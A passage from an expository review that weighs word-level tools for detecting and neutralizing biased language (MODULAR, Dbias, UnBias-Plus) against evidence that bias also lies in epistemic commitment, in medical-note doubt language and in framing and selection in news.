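Their other program, CONCURRENT, has no separate detector. BERT reads the biased sentence and a decoder like MODULAR's writes the neutral one directly. CONCURRENT is simpler to train, but a user cannot see which word prompted the edit. With MODULAR, the user can see the word and can also override the detector by setting the probabilities by hand. In a sentence about a man responsible for an "assassination" and a "massacre", selecting "assassination" made the program change it to "killing" and keep "massacre". Some of these forced edits garbled the sentence, but the design lets an editor accept, reject or redirect the program's choice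 of word.

MODULAR can also treat the same word differently in different sentences. It kept "dominant" in a report of a boxer's dominant performance but deleted it from a sentence about Jewish history and "other dominant peoples". A fixed word list could not have made that distinction. This is probably the best reply to the claim that replacing words must ignore context, because the program changes a single word but uses the whole sentence to determine whether to change it.

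### How people rated the results

Pryzant and colleagues tested both programs on 1,000 sentences and measured how often the output exactly matched the editor's correction. They also hired crowdworkers who had passed a test on recognizing subjective wording. The workers compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and rated bias and fluency on scales from −2 to 2. In the table below, a negative bias score means the edited version seemed less biased, and a negative fluency score means it read less well. The last column is the change in meaning, from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

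| Source of the edit | Exact match with the editor | Bias | Fluency | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged word | 38.2% | −0.324 | −0.253 | 1.108 |
| Substitute for the flagged word | 36.6% | −0.327 | −0.233 | 1.139 |
| Standard translation model (Transformer) | 24.3% | −0.458 | −0.259 | 0.905 |
| MODULAR | 45.8% | −0.467 | −0.078 | 0.996 |
| CONCURRENT | 44.9% | −0.423 | 0.132 | 0.758 |
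| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.551 | −0.077 | 1.128 |

MODULAR achieved about 85% of the reduction in bias that the editors did, and its sentences were as fluent as theirs. Deleting the flagged word achieved 59% and made sentences less fluent. So choosing a replacement based on the whole sentence works better than deleting the word.

Exact matches understate how often the programs succeeded, because a sentence can have more than one good correction. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 outputs that did not match the editor's version. In 42% of them, the program had made a different change, and the researchers judged four fifths of those changes to be valid neutralizations. If that holds generally, the share of acceptable edits is about 64%, rather than 46%. In another 38% of the 50, the program had changed nothing, which does no harm if a person is checking the text anyway.

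The editors' corrections, however, scored only −0.551 on a scale that runs to −2, so readers found the improvement from changing one word fairly modest even when a human made the change. MODULAR's bias score was also close to that of the standard translation model, which learned from the same pairs but has no component for finding loaded words. MODULAR did better than that model on fluency and on matching the editors. But CONCURRENT, which has no separate detector, matched the editors almost as often as MODULAR did. Since MODULAR and CONCURRENT both use BERT, much of the gain may come from BERT's knowledge of language rather than from finding the loaded word in a separate step.

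The programs also worked on other kinds of text. MODULAR's bias score was −0.511 on headlines from partisan news sites, −0.509 on partisan books and magazine articles, and −0.563 on sentences from Donald Trump's campaign speeches. CONCURRENT scored −0.393 on the headlines, but its effects on the other two were small and not statistically significant. The headlines are a fair test, though a campaign speech may not need neutralizing, since nobody expects it to be neutral. In one headline, MODULAR changed "Zuckerberg claims" to "Zuckerberg stated".

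### Tools for newsrooms and editors

Dbias, a Python package that Shaina Raza and colleagues released in 2022, applies the word-by-word approach to news. It classifies a text as biased or not, identifies the biased words, masks them, and suggests versions of the sentence with other words in their place.

Raza also helped develop a successor that relies on newer language models. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that marks each biased phrase in a text and gives its type of bias, its severity, an explanation and a suggested replacement. The toolkit also produces a neutral rewrite of the whole text. Users can compare the rewrite with the original or work through the highlighted phrases one at a time. The explanations improve on MODULAR, which gave a probability for each word but no reason.

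The developers tested two versions, built on the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, on 350 sentences from a collection of news writing that experts had labelled for bias. Half the sentences were biased. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged that the larger model reduced bias by 60.6% and the smaller one by 57.5%.

The smaller model caught more of the biased words, 85% against 71%. But it was worse at recognizing sentences that needed no correction, averaging 3.44 out of 5 against 4.16, and it invented content more often (5.3% against 3.6%). An editor who will check every suggestion may prefer the smaller model, since dismissing a false alarm takes only a moment. Someone processing thousands of articles without checking them should probably prefer the larger one, or avoid unchecked edits altogether.

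These figures are hard to compare with those for MODULAR. No human rated the output, and Radwan and colleagues report no scores for a human editor's corrections or for the same Qwen models without the extra training. A 60% reduction might be close to what a good editor achieves or far short of it. The bias scores also seem to be for the full rewrite rather than the individual replacements. If so, they support word-by-word repair only indirectly. The judge scored the individual replacements separately, giving the larger model 3.58 out of 5 and the smaller one 3.88.

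Radwan and colleagues recommend the toolkit as an assistant for reviewing bias, not as the final authority on neutrality. They note that different communities may read the same phrase differently, and that the smaller models may miss subtle framing or explain a complex article incompletely. A user in a specialized field would have to retrain the models. These limits are sensible and consistent with the case for word-level tools, which has always depended on a person making the final decision.

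### Job advertisements: does changing the words change what people do?

Raters can report that a sentence sounds less biased, but their ratings don't show whether the new wording affects readers. Researchers can test this with job advertisements by counting who applies. Companies also already sell software that flags loaded words in job advertisements and suggests neutral ones.

Much of the interest in replacing loaded words goes back to *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011), which listed words associated with stereotypes of men, such as "competitive" and "dominant", and of women, such as "supportive" and "understanding". In 493 online job ads, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% for female-dominated ones. A second sample of 3,640 ads for student placements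 showed a similar gap, 1.12% against 0.91%. Feminine words were about equally common in ads for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

They then wrote pairs of ads for the same job. The masculine ad for a nurse used the phrase "deliver superior medical treatment", and the feminine one described health care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients". Students estimated that women held 43% of the jobs when they read the masculine versions and 49% when they read the feminine ones. In another experiment, with 63 women and 33 men, the women rated the appeal of the masculine versions at 4.16 on a seven-point scale and the feminine ones at 4.50. The men tended to rate the masculine versions slightly higher.

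The last experiment tested an explanation by having 118 women each read one of two ads for a real estate agent. Those who saw the version with masculine wording found the job less appealing and expected to fit in less well, but were just as confident that they had the skills. Gaucher and colleagues concluded that the wording affects whether women feel they would belong. No participant in the earlier experiments mentioned the wording when asked what had influenced their answers, which suggests that such words can influence people without their noticing.

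These experiments have two weaknesses, though, as evidence for replacing words in real ads. First, the masculine test ads contained 8.4% masculine words, more than eight times the share in real ads for male-dominated occupations. Second, they compared these ads with ads full of feminine words, not with neutral ones. Gaucher and colleagues were also wary of recommending feminine wording, because employers might then expect female applicants to be "nice" and penalize those who were not.

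The software that grew out of such research also lacks a common standard. In *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022) ran about 160,000 ads through four tools on the German market and found that the tools assessed the ads differently, even though all four draw on the same body of psychological research. Users may be able to inspect a tool's word list, but they still have to decide which list to trust.

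Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied behaviour on a much larger scale and found negligible effects. Their data covered 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. When an ad's wording was one standard deviation more feminine, a typical amount of variation between ads, the probability that a woman rather than a man would inquire was only 0.3% higher.

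They also ran an experiment in which about 1,500 people who had clicked to learn more about a part-time research assistant job saw a feminine, masculine or neutral description of it. The wording made no statistically significant difference to whether women applied. This is better evidence than the laboratory ratings, because the participants were deciding whether to apply for a job. But the wording could only affect people who had already shown an interest, and the job was not in a male-dominated field, where one would expect masculine words to do the most harm.

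Kang and He, in *A fair hiring hack*, report a more encouraging result from such a field. A large Canadian investment firm advertised the same entry-level job nearly every month. In January 2019, Kang and He replaced masculine words in the ad with neutral ones, such as "passion for capital markets" with "interest in capital markets", and checked with the firm that the content was unchanged. Masculine words fell from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%, a realistic change, unlike the one in the laboratory. The proportion of women among the applicants immediately rose by about four per cent and stayed higher for ten months.

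If that means four percentage points, the gain is substantial for a job in which women made up roughly a fifth of applicants. But the evidence comes from one ad at one firm and compares earlier applicants with later ones, so anything else that changed in 2019 could have contributed. A randomized follow-up with 790 people found the effect only in some of them. Among those with experience in male-dominated industries, the neutral ad appealed more to women who identified strongly as women and to men who identified only weakly as men. It made no difference to the other women.

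Two recent field experiments, both on grammatical gender rather than loaded vocabulary, suggest why the results vary so much. In Spanish, employers traditionally use the masculine "ingeniero" for an engineer of either sex. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, revised 2026), Del Carpio and Fujiwara had a Latin American job site rewrite a random half of its technology ads in gender-neutral language, such as "ingeniera/o". Across all 2,201 ads analysed, the share of women among applicants did not change (the estimate was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7).

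The effect varied with how many similar ads posted at about the same time were also neutral. When few were, the rewritten ad attracted a larger share of women, by 3.7 points on a base of 14.6%, but when many were, there was no detectable effect. Del Carpio and Fujiwara think that women take the neutral form as a sign of what the employer is like. In a separate survey of 546 women trained for technology jobs, respondents expected companies that used it to employ more women and to offer a better balance between work and life. Once most ads use the form, it no longer distinguishes one employer from another. A single firm could therefore benefit from changing its words, while a rule requiring every firm to do so might achieve little, at least in the short run.

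Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, found a similar pattern with German job titles. Changing "Entwickler" (developer) to the inclusive "Entwickler:in" had no effect on average across 1,898 ads. But in business and management jobs, applications from women rose by about 50%, and applications from men did not fall. Marketing and sales jobs showed no comparable effect, and information technology jobs showed one only when the employer was not a technology company. Gorny and colleagues suggest that the title matters when applicants are unsure what the employer is like. They had planned to analyse the three job categories separately but had not predicted which would show an effect, so the 50% increase needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

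Some gendered words in a job ad also describe the job. *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) analysed about 158,000 ads and 6.45 million applications in India. The words that employers associated with men included terms for frequent travel and unusual working hours, and ads containing these terms offered higher pay but drew a smaller share of women. An employer who deleted them might well receive more applications from women, but those applicants would not learn about the travel or hours until the interview.

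## The case that bias lies in what a sentence presents as known

Words such as "pilfered" and "McMansion" express an attitude, and a reader who objects to the attitude can usually find the word. Epistemological bias, which misstates how certain a claim is, need not express any attitude. Recasens and colleagues cite a Wikipedia article on meditation in which the first research on a technique had "revealed" that it produces a unique state, until an editor changed the verb to "indicated". "Revealed" doesn't praise or insult anybody, but people can only reveal what is true, so the original wording treated the effect as settled.

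A list of loaded words will miss this kind of bias. Adding "revealed" to the list would not help much, because the verb is fair when the finding is sound. The argument draws on linguistic research, much of it from the 1970s, into how a verb can commit a writer to the truth of the clause that follows it.

### How wording commits a writer to a claim

Kiparsky and Kiparsky (1970), in *Fact*, separated factive verbs, such as "regret" and "forget", from non-factive ones, such as "suppose" and "claim". Someone who says "I regret that it is raining" presupposes the clause after the verb, called its complement, which means taking it for granted instead of asserting it. Someone who says "I suppose that it is raining" does not presuppose it.

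A presupposition survives when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "I don't regret that it is raining" still implies that it is raining, and "Are you dismayed that our money is gone?" still presupposes that the money is gone. This makes presupposed claims awkward to dispute. Another Wikipedia article said that a man "realized" that the oppression of black people owed more to economic exploitation than to innate racism. If a reader objects that he didn't realize this, the objection seems to be about the man's state of mind, and the claim about oppression goes unchallenged. The editor's version, "His stand was that", does not presuppose that the claim is true.

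Karttunen's *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions* (1971) helps explain why "indicated" is weaker than "revealed". He analysed "indicate" as causing somebody to believe something and "prove" as causing somebody to know it, and people can believe what is false. The writer's own commitment depends on who is said to believe the claim. "This indicates to Sally that Max is a liar" leaves the writer free to disagree, but "This indicates to me that Max is a liar" does not. The meditation sentence names nobody, so readers may well assume that the writer is convinced, which means the edit reduced the writer's commitment without quite removing it.

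Karttunen also described implicative verbs, which indicate whether an event happened. "Sam managed to solve the problem" implies that he solved it, and "Sam didn't manage to solve the problem" implies that he did not. "Force" implies an outcome only when it is not negated. If John forced Mary to stay home, she stayed, but if he did not force her, she may have stayed anyway.

Recasens and colleagues count "coerced into accepting" as an implicative, although "coerce" seems to behave like "force". An article mentioned a computer engineer "who was coerced into accepting a plea bargain", and an editor shortened this to "who accepted a plea bargain". The engineer accepted the bargain in both versions, but by cutting "coerced", the editor removed the claim that he did so unwillingly. Similarly, "murdered" entails "killed" and adds that the killing was unlawful and premeditated.

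Another group, the assertive verbs described in *On assertive predicates* (Hooper, 1975), present their complement as something that somebody asserts. "Kuypers claimed" and "Kuypers stated" both report an assertion without presupposing that Kuypers was right, but only "claimed" casts doubt on it. An editor therefore can't tell whether a verb casts doubt just from knowing that it is assertive.

Recasens and colleagues group "point out" with "claim" as a verb that casts doubt. Kiparsky and Kiparsky's analysis seems better, because they define pointing something out as making somebody aware of a fact. Their definition also explains why Wikipedia editors removed "point out" before a contested statement and inserted it before an accepted one.

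Hedges, such as "may", "possibly" and "apparently", weaken a writer's commitment to a statement. Recasens and colleagues took their hedges from a list that the linguist Ken Hyland published in 2005. Editors trying to make articles more neutral have both added and removed hedges. One changed "will" to "may" in a prediction that eliminating the profit motive "will decrease" medical innovation. Another deleted "possibly" from a sentence about rural areas having "a possibly higher standard of living".

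### How common these edits are

Recasens and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 neutrality edits by the kind of bias each corrected. Epistemological bias accounted for 43 and framing bias for 57.

| Kind of bias | Example of an edit | Edits out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemological: entailments, including implicatives | "murdered" to "killed" | 25 |
| Epistemological: assertive verbs | "claimed" to "stated" | 11 |
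| Epistemological: hedges | "possibly higher" to "higher" | 4 |
| Epistemological: factive verbs | "realized" to "His stand was" | 3 |
| Framing: one-sided terms | "liberated" to "captured" | 38 |
| Framing: subjective intensifiers | "fantastic" to "accurate" | 19 |

The 43% comes from only 100 edits, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. Pryzant and colleagues later classified 25% of their own sample as epistemological. At either rate, epistemological bias is common enough that an editing tool should address it.

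The breakdown weakens the case somewhat, however. More than half of the epistemological edits concern entailments, and some of those look much like ordinary loaded words. A word list could include "murdered" as easily as "pilfered". The edits to assertive verbs, hedges and factives most clearly adjust how far a reader should believe a claim, but they make up only 18 of the 100 edits. The argument is clearest for factives, which account for just 3.

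### One sentence under two states of the evidence

According to Recasens and colleagues, a factive verb is unbiased if the relevant community accepts its complement as true, and biased if only one viewpoint does. Whether the verb is biased thus depends on something outside the sentence. For example, "The trial revealed that the supplement shortens colds" presents a doubtful result as fact if the trial had 40 participants and four much larger trials have since found no effect. In that case, an editor should change the sentence. If a dozen large trials have instead confirmed the result, the sentence is fair, and replacing "revealed" with a more cautious verb would suggest doubt where there is little.

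| Wording | Larger trials found no effect | A dozen large trials agree |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial revealed that the supplement shortens colds" | Much too certain | Fair |
| "The trial suggested that the supplement shortens colds" | Fair, if the article mentions the other trials | Somewhat too doubtful |
| "The researchers claim that the supplement shortens colds" | Fair, if a little harsh | Much too doubtful |

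One can express the argument as a subtraction:

slant = commitment the wording conveys − commitment the evidence warrants

A positive result means the writer has overstated the claim, and a negative one means the writer has cast unjustified doubt on it. A word list can at best estimate the first quantity. A program that changes every "revealed" to "suggested" lowers the commitment by about the same amount each time, so it corrects the sentence about the discredited trial but casts unjustified doubt on the confirmed result.

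Even the same verb can convey different commitments. Kiparsky and Kiparsky noted that "report", "announce" and "admit" can be factive or not, depending on the grammar of what follows. "They reported the enemy's having suffered a decisive defeat" implies that the speaker believes the report, whereas "They reported the enemy to have suffered a decisive defeat" does not. In *Some observations on factivity* (1971), Karttunen argued that the main verb alone does not determine whether the complement is presupposed. For example, "realize" can lose its presupposition after "if". Someone who says "If I realize later that I have not told the truth" admits only that this is possible, but with "regret" in place of "realize", the speaker admits not having told the truth. Linguists still disagree about which verbs are factive, as Degen and Tonhauser note in *Are there factive predicates?*.

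These complications are less serious for word-level methods than the missing evidence is. A program can learn to recognize an "if" clause because it appears in the text, but the text may not mention the four larger trials at all.

### Doubt about what patients report

Casting unjustified doubt on someone's own account can wrong that person as well as mislead the reader. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker wrote that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. By this definition, using a doubtful word such as "claims" is an injustice only if the doubt is undeserved and caused by prejudice.

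In *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues looked for signs of testimonial injustice in medical records. They read 600 notes from an internal medicine clinic and identified three ways physicians seemed to express disbelief. Some used judgment words, such as "claims" and "insists". Others put a patient's words in quotation marks, as in a note that the patient had a "reaction" to a medication. The most common way was to use evidentials, which attribute information to the patient, as in "the patient reports that the headache started yesterday". The researchers then used programs to count all three in 9,251 notes that 165 physicians wrote about 3,374 patients in 2017.

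The odds that a note contained a judgment word were 56% higher for Black patients than for White ones, and the odds that it contained quotation marks were 94% higher. Notes about Black patients also had 1.52 more evidentials on average. After the team accounted for each physician having written many of the notes, these figures fell to 25%, 48% and 0.32, but all remained statistically significant. The odds of quotation marks were also 22% higher for women than for men, but judgment words and evidentials did not differ by sex.

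The drop after adjustment suggests that physicians who wrote doubtfully about all their patients tended to see more Black patients. Beach and colleagues think racial bias could have produced that habit too, although their data cannot show this. They also had no information on patients' income or education, and the notes came from a single clinic.

Wording that expresses doubt about a patient in a medical record can affect treatment. In an earlier randomized experiment that Beach and colleagues cite, physicians who read a note with stigmatizing language thought worse of the hypothetical patient and prescribed less pain medication than those who read a neutral version.

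Many of the words the researchers counted can also be harmless. Somnath Saha, one of the researchers, accepts in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients* that there are good reasons to use quotation marks and evidentials, but he asks why harmless usage would vary with race and gender. His argument is reasonable for thousands of notes, but an editor cannot use it to decide which instances of "reports" to change. Some of the difference in quotation marks may also come from physicians quoting dialect or colloquial speech, which could show prejudice without showing disbelief.

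The verb "states" shows how hard it would be to write a general list of biased words. Beach and colleagues listed it as a judgment word. On Wikipedia, an editor chose "stated" as the neutral replacement for "claimed", and Recasens and colleagues agree that the verb is usually neutral. Both views could be right, since physicians and encyclopedia editors have different conventions. But a tool that applied either field's list to the other would make the wrong changes.

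*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) searched 54,936 hospital admission notes for 13 terms. At least one term appeared in 71% of the notes, and the adjusted odds of this were 21% higher for Black patients than for White patients. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of the notes, while "claims" appeared in only 0.27%. Most of this "doubt language" was therefore routine attribution, which does not usually mean that the physician disbelieved the patient.

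The "more neutral" alternatives that Lee and colleagues offer show how a correction can err in the opposite direction, by presenting a patient's claim as fact. They would replace "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications". The physician did not see her take them, so the new sentence claims more than the physician knows. In another example, "Patient does not believe that hepatitis C is active" becomes "Patient does not have active hepatitis". If the patient is mistaken, the next doctor will read her mistake as a medical finding. The original wording correctly identifies the source of the information, though it may sound sceptical.

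Physicians can also express doubt through punctuation alone. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* quotes a note that a patient takes albuterol for "chronic bronchitis", with the diagnosis in quotation marks. A program would have to work out that the physician was not just quoting the patient, and then delete the quotation marks. Sometimes there is no wording to correct. *Medical misogyny*, an article on women's healthcare in the United Kingdom, describes a pre-emptive form of testimonial injustice in which the hearer never asks for a person's account because the hearer has already judged that person not credible.

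### Could a program find out what is known?

Supporters of word-level methods can reply that a detector can also use a word's context. The one that Recasens and colleagues built checked the two words on either side for hedges and factives. It also considered how often editors had changed the word in earlier versions of the article. But the neighboring words will rarely show what research on meditation has established.

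Recasens and colleagues suggested that later detectors could use methods from research on veridicality, which concerns whether a text presents events as having really happened. Those methods would better measure how committed the writer is to a claim, but not how much commitment the evidence warrants. Recasens and colleagues also suggested checking whether the document as a whole gives a balanced account. That might help when an article mentions the opposing evidence somewhere, but not when the writer has left it out.

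Measuring commitment is difficult, as Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) found in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*. They wanted to know whether articles for and against genetically modified food differed in how scientific they sounded, and they used hedging as a sign of scientific style. They first had to check that scientists hedge more than journalists, because earlier researchers disagreed. Some had found that popular accounts strip the hedges from scientific findings, while others had found plenty of hedging in popular articles.

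Two annotators labelled 200 sentences, half from scientific abstracts and half from American newspapers. Of the 153 sentences on which they agreed, 20% of the scientific ones and 28% of the newspaper ones expressed uncertainty. Choi and colleagues had expected more uncertainty in the scientific sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant. The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as uncertainty. One of them considered a statement that cassava production had "increased more than threefold" uncertain because of the words "more than".

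To examine more text, Choi and colleagues trained a program on phrases that other annotators had marked as signs of uncertainty. On biomedical papers, its precision was 84% and its recall 92%. On the sentences about modified food, these fell to 54% and 68%. Adding phrases from Wikipedia raised recall to 93% but cut precision to 21%, so about four in five of the sentences it flagged were not uncertain. One version of the program found more uncertainty in the newspapers (19% of sentences) than in the abstracts (16%). A version tuned on the labelled sentences found slightly more in the abstracts (15%) than in the newspapers (14%).

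Choi and colleagues considered these results unreliable and never compared the two sides of the debate, although they had collected 404 texts from each. A current language model would probably recognize hedges much better than their program did, but an accurate count still wouldn't show which side was slanted. Calling a modified crop "possibly safe" is accurate if the evidence for its safety is weak, but misleading if that evidence is strong.

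The best evidence for using context comes from a much larger study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, in which Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) analysed 13 million medical notes about 1.5 million patients. They left out quotation marks and evidentials, which often do not express doubt, and no longer counted "states". They then trained a language model to distinguish between uses of the remaining terms. For example, "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on what a patient has said, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" portrays him as demanding. The model classified 92% of such excerpts correctly.

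With this stricter approach, only 0.82% of notes contained language that undermined a patient's credibility, compared with the 71% that Lee and colleagues reported for admission notes at other hospitals. The racial difference remained, with the adjusted odds of such language 29% higher for Black patients than for White ones. Black patients were also less likely to receive a compliment such as "good historian", meaning someone who gives a reliable account of their medical history. The gap in undermining language was larger for phrases questioning patients' competence, such as "poor historian" (50%), than for words questioning their honesty, such as "claims" (16%).

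Context can therefore show whether "insists" expresses doubt, but not whether the patient has stopped drinking. Beach and colleagues acknowledge that doubt is sometimes justified, and they do not infer from a single use of one of these words that a clinician is biased. Their evidence of unfairness comes from comparing groups of patients after allowing for differences such as age, insurance and diagnoses of mental illness. An editing program has only the note, so it cannot make such a comparison or determine whether this particular patient deserved to be believed.

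A more ambitious reply is that a program could check the facts. For a public claim with a large literature, such as whether a supplement shortens colds, a language model that can search for the trials might find enough evidence to choose between "revealed" and "suggested". It would need to identify reliable sources, and a mistake would make the text more slanted. Private testimony often can't be checked by searching. A pharmacy's records may show that a patient collected her insulin, but not that she took it.

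If fact-checking did work, supporters of word-level methods would be partly right, since the correction would often still be a single word. But the program would detect the bias by comparing a claim with the evidence, and would use the list of suspect words at most to decide where to start looking.

### Linking a word to a stereotype

In *Epistemic Bias as a Means for the Automated Detection of Injustices* (2024, revised January 2026), Andrews and Chiazor try to connect wording with prejudice. Their system is meant to help journalists notice testimonial injustice, unfair attacks on a person's character and unfair framing. It first uses a version of Pryzant and colleagues' detector to select the word most likely to be biased, then looks that word up in linguists' lists to identify the type of bias. Two other models generate stereotypes that the sentence might call to mind, and the system shows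 the user the one closest in meaning to the sentence.

The word lists seem to add little to what the language model has already learned. In the second round of training, which produced Andrews and Chiazor's final model, accuracy was 74.2% with features based on word lists and grammar, and 72.4% without them.

The researchers tried the system on headlines about Meghan Markle and Kate Middleton, who both married into the British royal family. They took most of the first 20 headlines from articles about the press's double standards, so the sample already contained a contrast between the women. The system rated some of the Middleton headlines as positive and none of the Markle ones. In a fairer test on about 1,600 headlines, most were neutral in tone and showed little difference between the women, but among the negative ones, subjective wording was more common in headlines about Markle.

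Andrews and Chiazor also showed 16 of the headlines to journalists, editors, teachers and other people with experience of writing. The system chose the same word as the 22 valid respondents 52% of the time and the same stereotype 41% of the time. Agreement was strongest on obvious cases. In "Meghan Markle spent a staggering £38,000 on her clothes for a charity trip", 20 respondents picked "staggering", as the system did. Recasens and colleagues would class "staggering" as a subjective intensifier, a form of framing bias. It exaggerates the spending but does not affect whether anyone believes Markle, so we can learn little about testimonial injustice from this example.

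The word and the stereotype are also only loosely linked, because the system generates stereotypes from the whole headline and ranks them by their similarity to it, without using the word it selected. For "staggering", it offered "personal spending habits", which is more a topic than a stereotype. The procedure doesn't show that the word brought the stereotype to mind, or that prejudice led the journalist to choose the word.

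The system still selects only one word per sentence, which Andrews and Chiazor acknowledge as a limitation. In the headline "Kate's morning sickness cure? Prince William gifted with an avocado for pregnant Duchess", eight respondents picked "cure" and eight picked "gifted", but the system could show only "gifted". In "Meghan Markle's beloved avocado linked to human rights abuse and drought, millennial shame", the system chose "beloved", as did 18 of the respondents. Deleting that word would leave the claim that Markle's avocado is linked to human rights abuse. Andrews and Chiazor also plan to add a check on whether a statement is true.

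## The case that bias lies in framing, selection and tone

The headline about Meghan Markle's avocado is slanted mainly because it puts her name next to "human rights abuse". Fact-checking might not fix that, because avocado farming may well cause the problems the headline mentions, and Markle may well like avocados. A passage containing only true statements in ordinary words can still push readers towards one view of its subject.

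### Selection and emphasis

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what to do about it. Later researchers on slanted language have borrowed the definition. A writer can make a fact salient without a loaded word, by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol. Entman's definition is therefore much broader than the "framing bias" of Recasens and colleagues, which covers only the use of subjective or one-sided terms.

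Entman illustrates the definition with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first program would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of participants chose the first program. When the same programs were described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, only 22% chose it.

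"Saved" and "die" are plain words, and both descriptions are accurate, so it is hard to see which word an editor should replace. It would be better to give readers both outcomes, that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

What a text leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War presented two options, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reporter could have described both options in impartial language and still not told readers about the third. Entman also criticized researchers who measure slant by adding up positive and negative terms, because some terms are much more prominent than others. But he warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences anyone, because readers' existing beliefs affect what they notice.

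### Facts that slant a news story

Fan, White and colleagues built BASIL, a collection of annotated news articles, to find out how common this kind of slant is (*In Plain Sight*, 2019). They chose 100 news events from 2010 to 2019 and collected three articles on each, one from Fox News, one from the New York Times and one from the Huffington Post. Two annotators read each set of three without knowing which outlet had published which article, and marked every passage that seemed likely to affect a reader's feelings about the main people or groups involved. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of annotations.

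The annotators labelled a passage as lexical bias if the slant came from the writer's wording, and as informational bias if it came from the content, such as a tangential detail, speculation or background. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 1,249 (72%) were informational and 478 (28%) were lexical. The informational share was between 69% and 74% at each of the three outlets.

One set of articles covered Democratic presidential candidates' demands to see the report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox News added that several candidates "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses" through petitions for the report's release. The detail may be accurate, and none of the words is loaded, but it implies that the candidates were exploiting the affair. Fan and colleagues point out that it would be harmless in an article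 about how campaigns recruit supporters. An editor with a list of loaded words would much more easily catch a phrase from another Fox story, "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions".

Almost half of the informational bias (48.7%) was inside quotations. An editor can't replace a word in a quotation without misquoting the speaker. To fix the bias, the editor has to choose a different quotation or add a reply from the other side, and both require material from outside the sentence.

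When the annotators disagreed about whether a detail was slanted or just relevant, they also checked the other two articles in the set. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant to the event. A program that processes one sentence at a time cannot make that comparison.

The 72% figure is less reliable than it looks because the annotators often disagreed at first. Fan and colleagues measured the overlap between the annotators' markings with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when two sets match perfectly. The score was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. Lexical bias was rarer, which makes a low score more likely, but the result gives little reason to think that loaded words are easier to identify. The annotators' politics also affected their judgment, and they sometimes marked a policy they disliked as a negative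 detail about the politician who supported it.

The count also leaves out pure omissions, since annotators can only mark words that are on the page. One way to find omissions is to compare many articles on the same kind of event. *To Protect and To Serve?* (Ziems, 2021) analysed 82,000 news articles about 7,000 police killings in the United States. Conservative outlets emphasised victims who were armed or attacking an officer more than liberal outlets did, and were more likely to mention a victim's criminal record. Liberal outlets more often highlighted the victim's race and that the victim was unarmed. Each outlet could defend each of these statements as true and relevant. Replacing the word "unarmed" would not make the two sets of articles alike, because they differ in which facts they report.

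### How grammar assigns responsibility

Two sentences can report the same facts in nearly the same words and still differ in slant. *More than Words* (Greene and Resnik, 2009) compares "a soldier veered his jeep into a crowded market and killed three civilians" with "a soldier's jeep veered into a crowded market, causing three civilian deaths". A prosecutor would prefer the first sentence because it describes the soldier steering the jeep and killing the civilians. A defence lawyer would prefer the second, in which the jeep veers, the deaths follow, and the soldier appears only as the jeep's owner.

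In a test of whether readers notice such differences, 31 volunteers read short crime reports with alternative headlines, such as "Man suffocates 24-year old woman", "Suffocation kills 24-year-old woman" and "24-year-old woman is suffocated". They rated how sympathetic each headline was to the killer. They found headlines that made the killer the subject of an active verb significantly less sympathetic to him than either alternative.

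Another 18 volunteers rated what such sentences implied, including how likely the subject was to have chosen to be involved. The more a sentence implied a choice, the less sympathetic the matching headline seemed (correlation −0.78). Implied choice is a plausible explanation of the effect, though the correlation was calculated from only 24 sentences, all about killing.

Greene and Resnik then trained a program to tell whether a document came from a website for or against the death penalty. It classified 68.4% of documents correctly using common pairs of words, and 82.1% using the grammar around 14 verbs of killing and their related nouns, such as whether "murder" had an object and whether "prisoner" was its subject. But in a separate test, the grammar around 14 other frequent verbs did no better than word pairs. Grammar therefore helped only in combination with the right vocabulary, so the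 two are hard to treat as alternatives.

The largest study of this kind of slant is about television news. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, started from the plain sentence "A police officer killed a man" and looked for four ways of making the officer's role less clear:

- the passive voice ("a man was killed by a police officer")
- leaving out the killer ("a man was killed")
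- turning the action into a noun ("officer-involved shooting")
- using a verb that needs no killer ("a man died")

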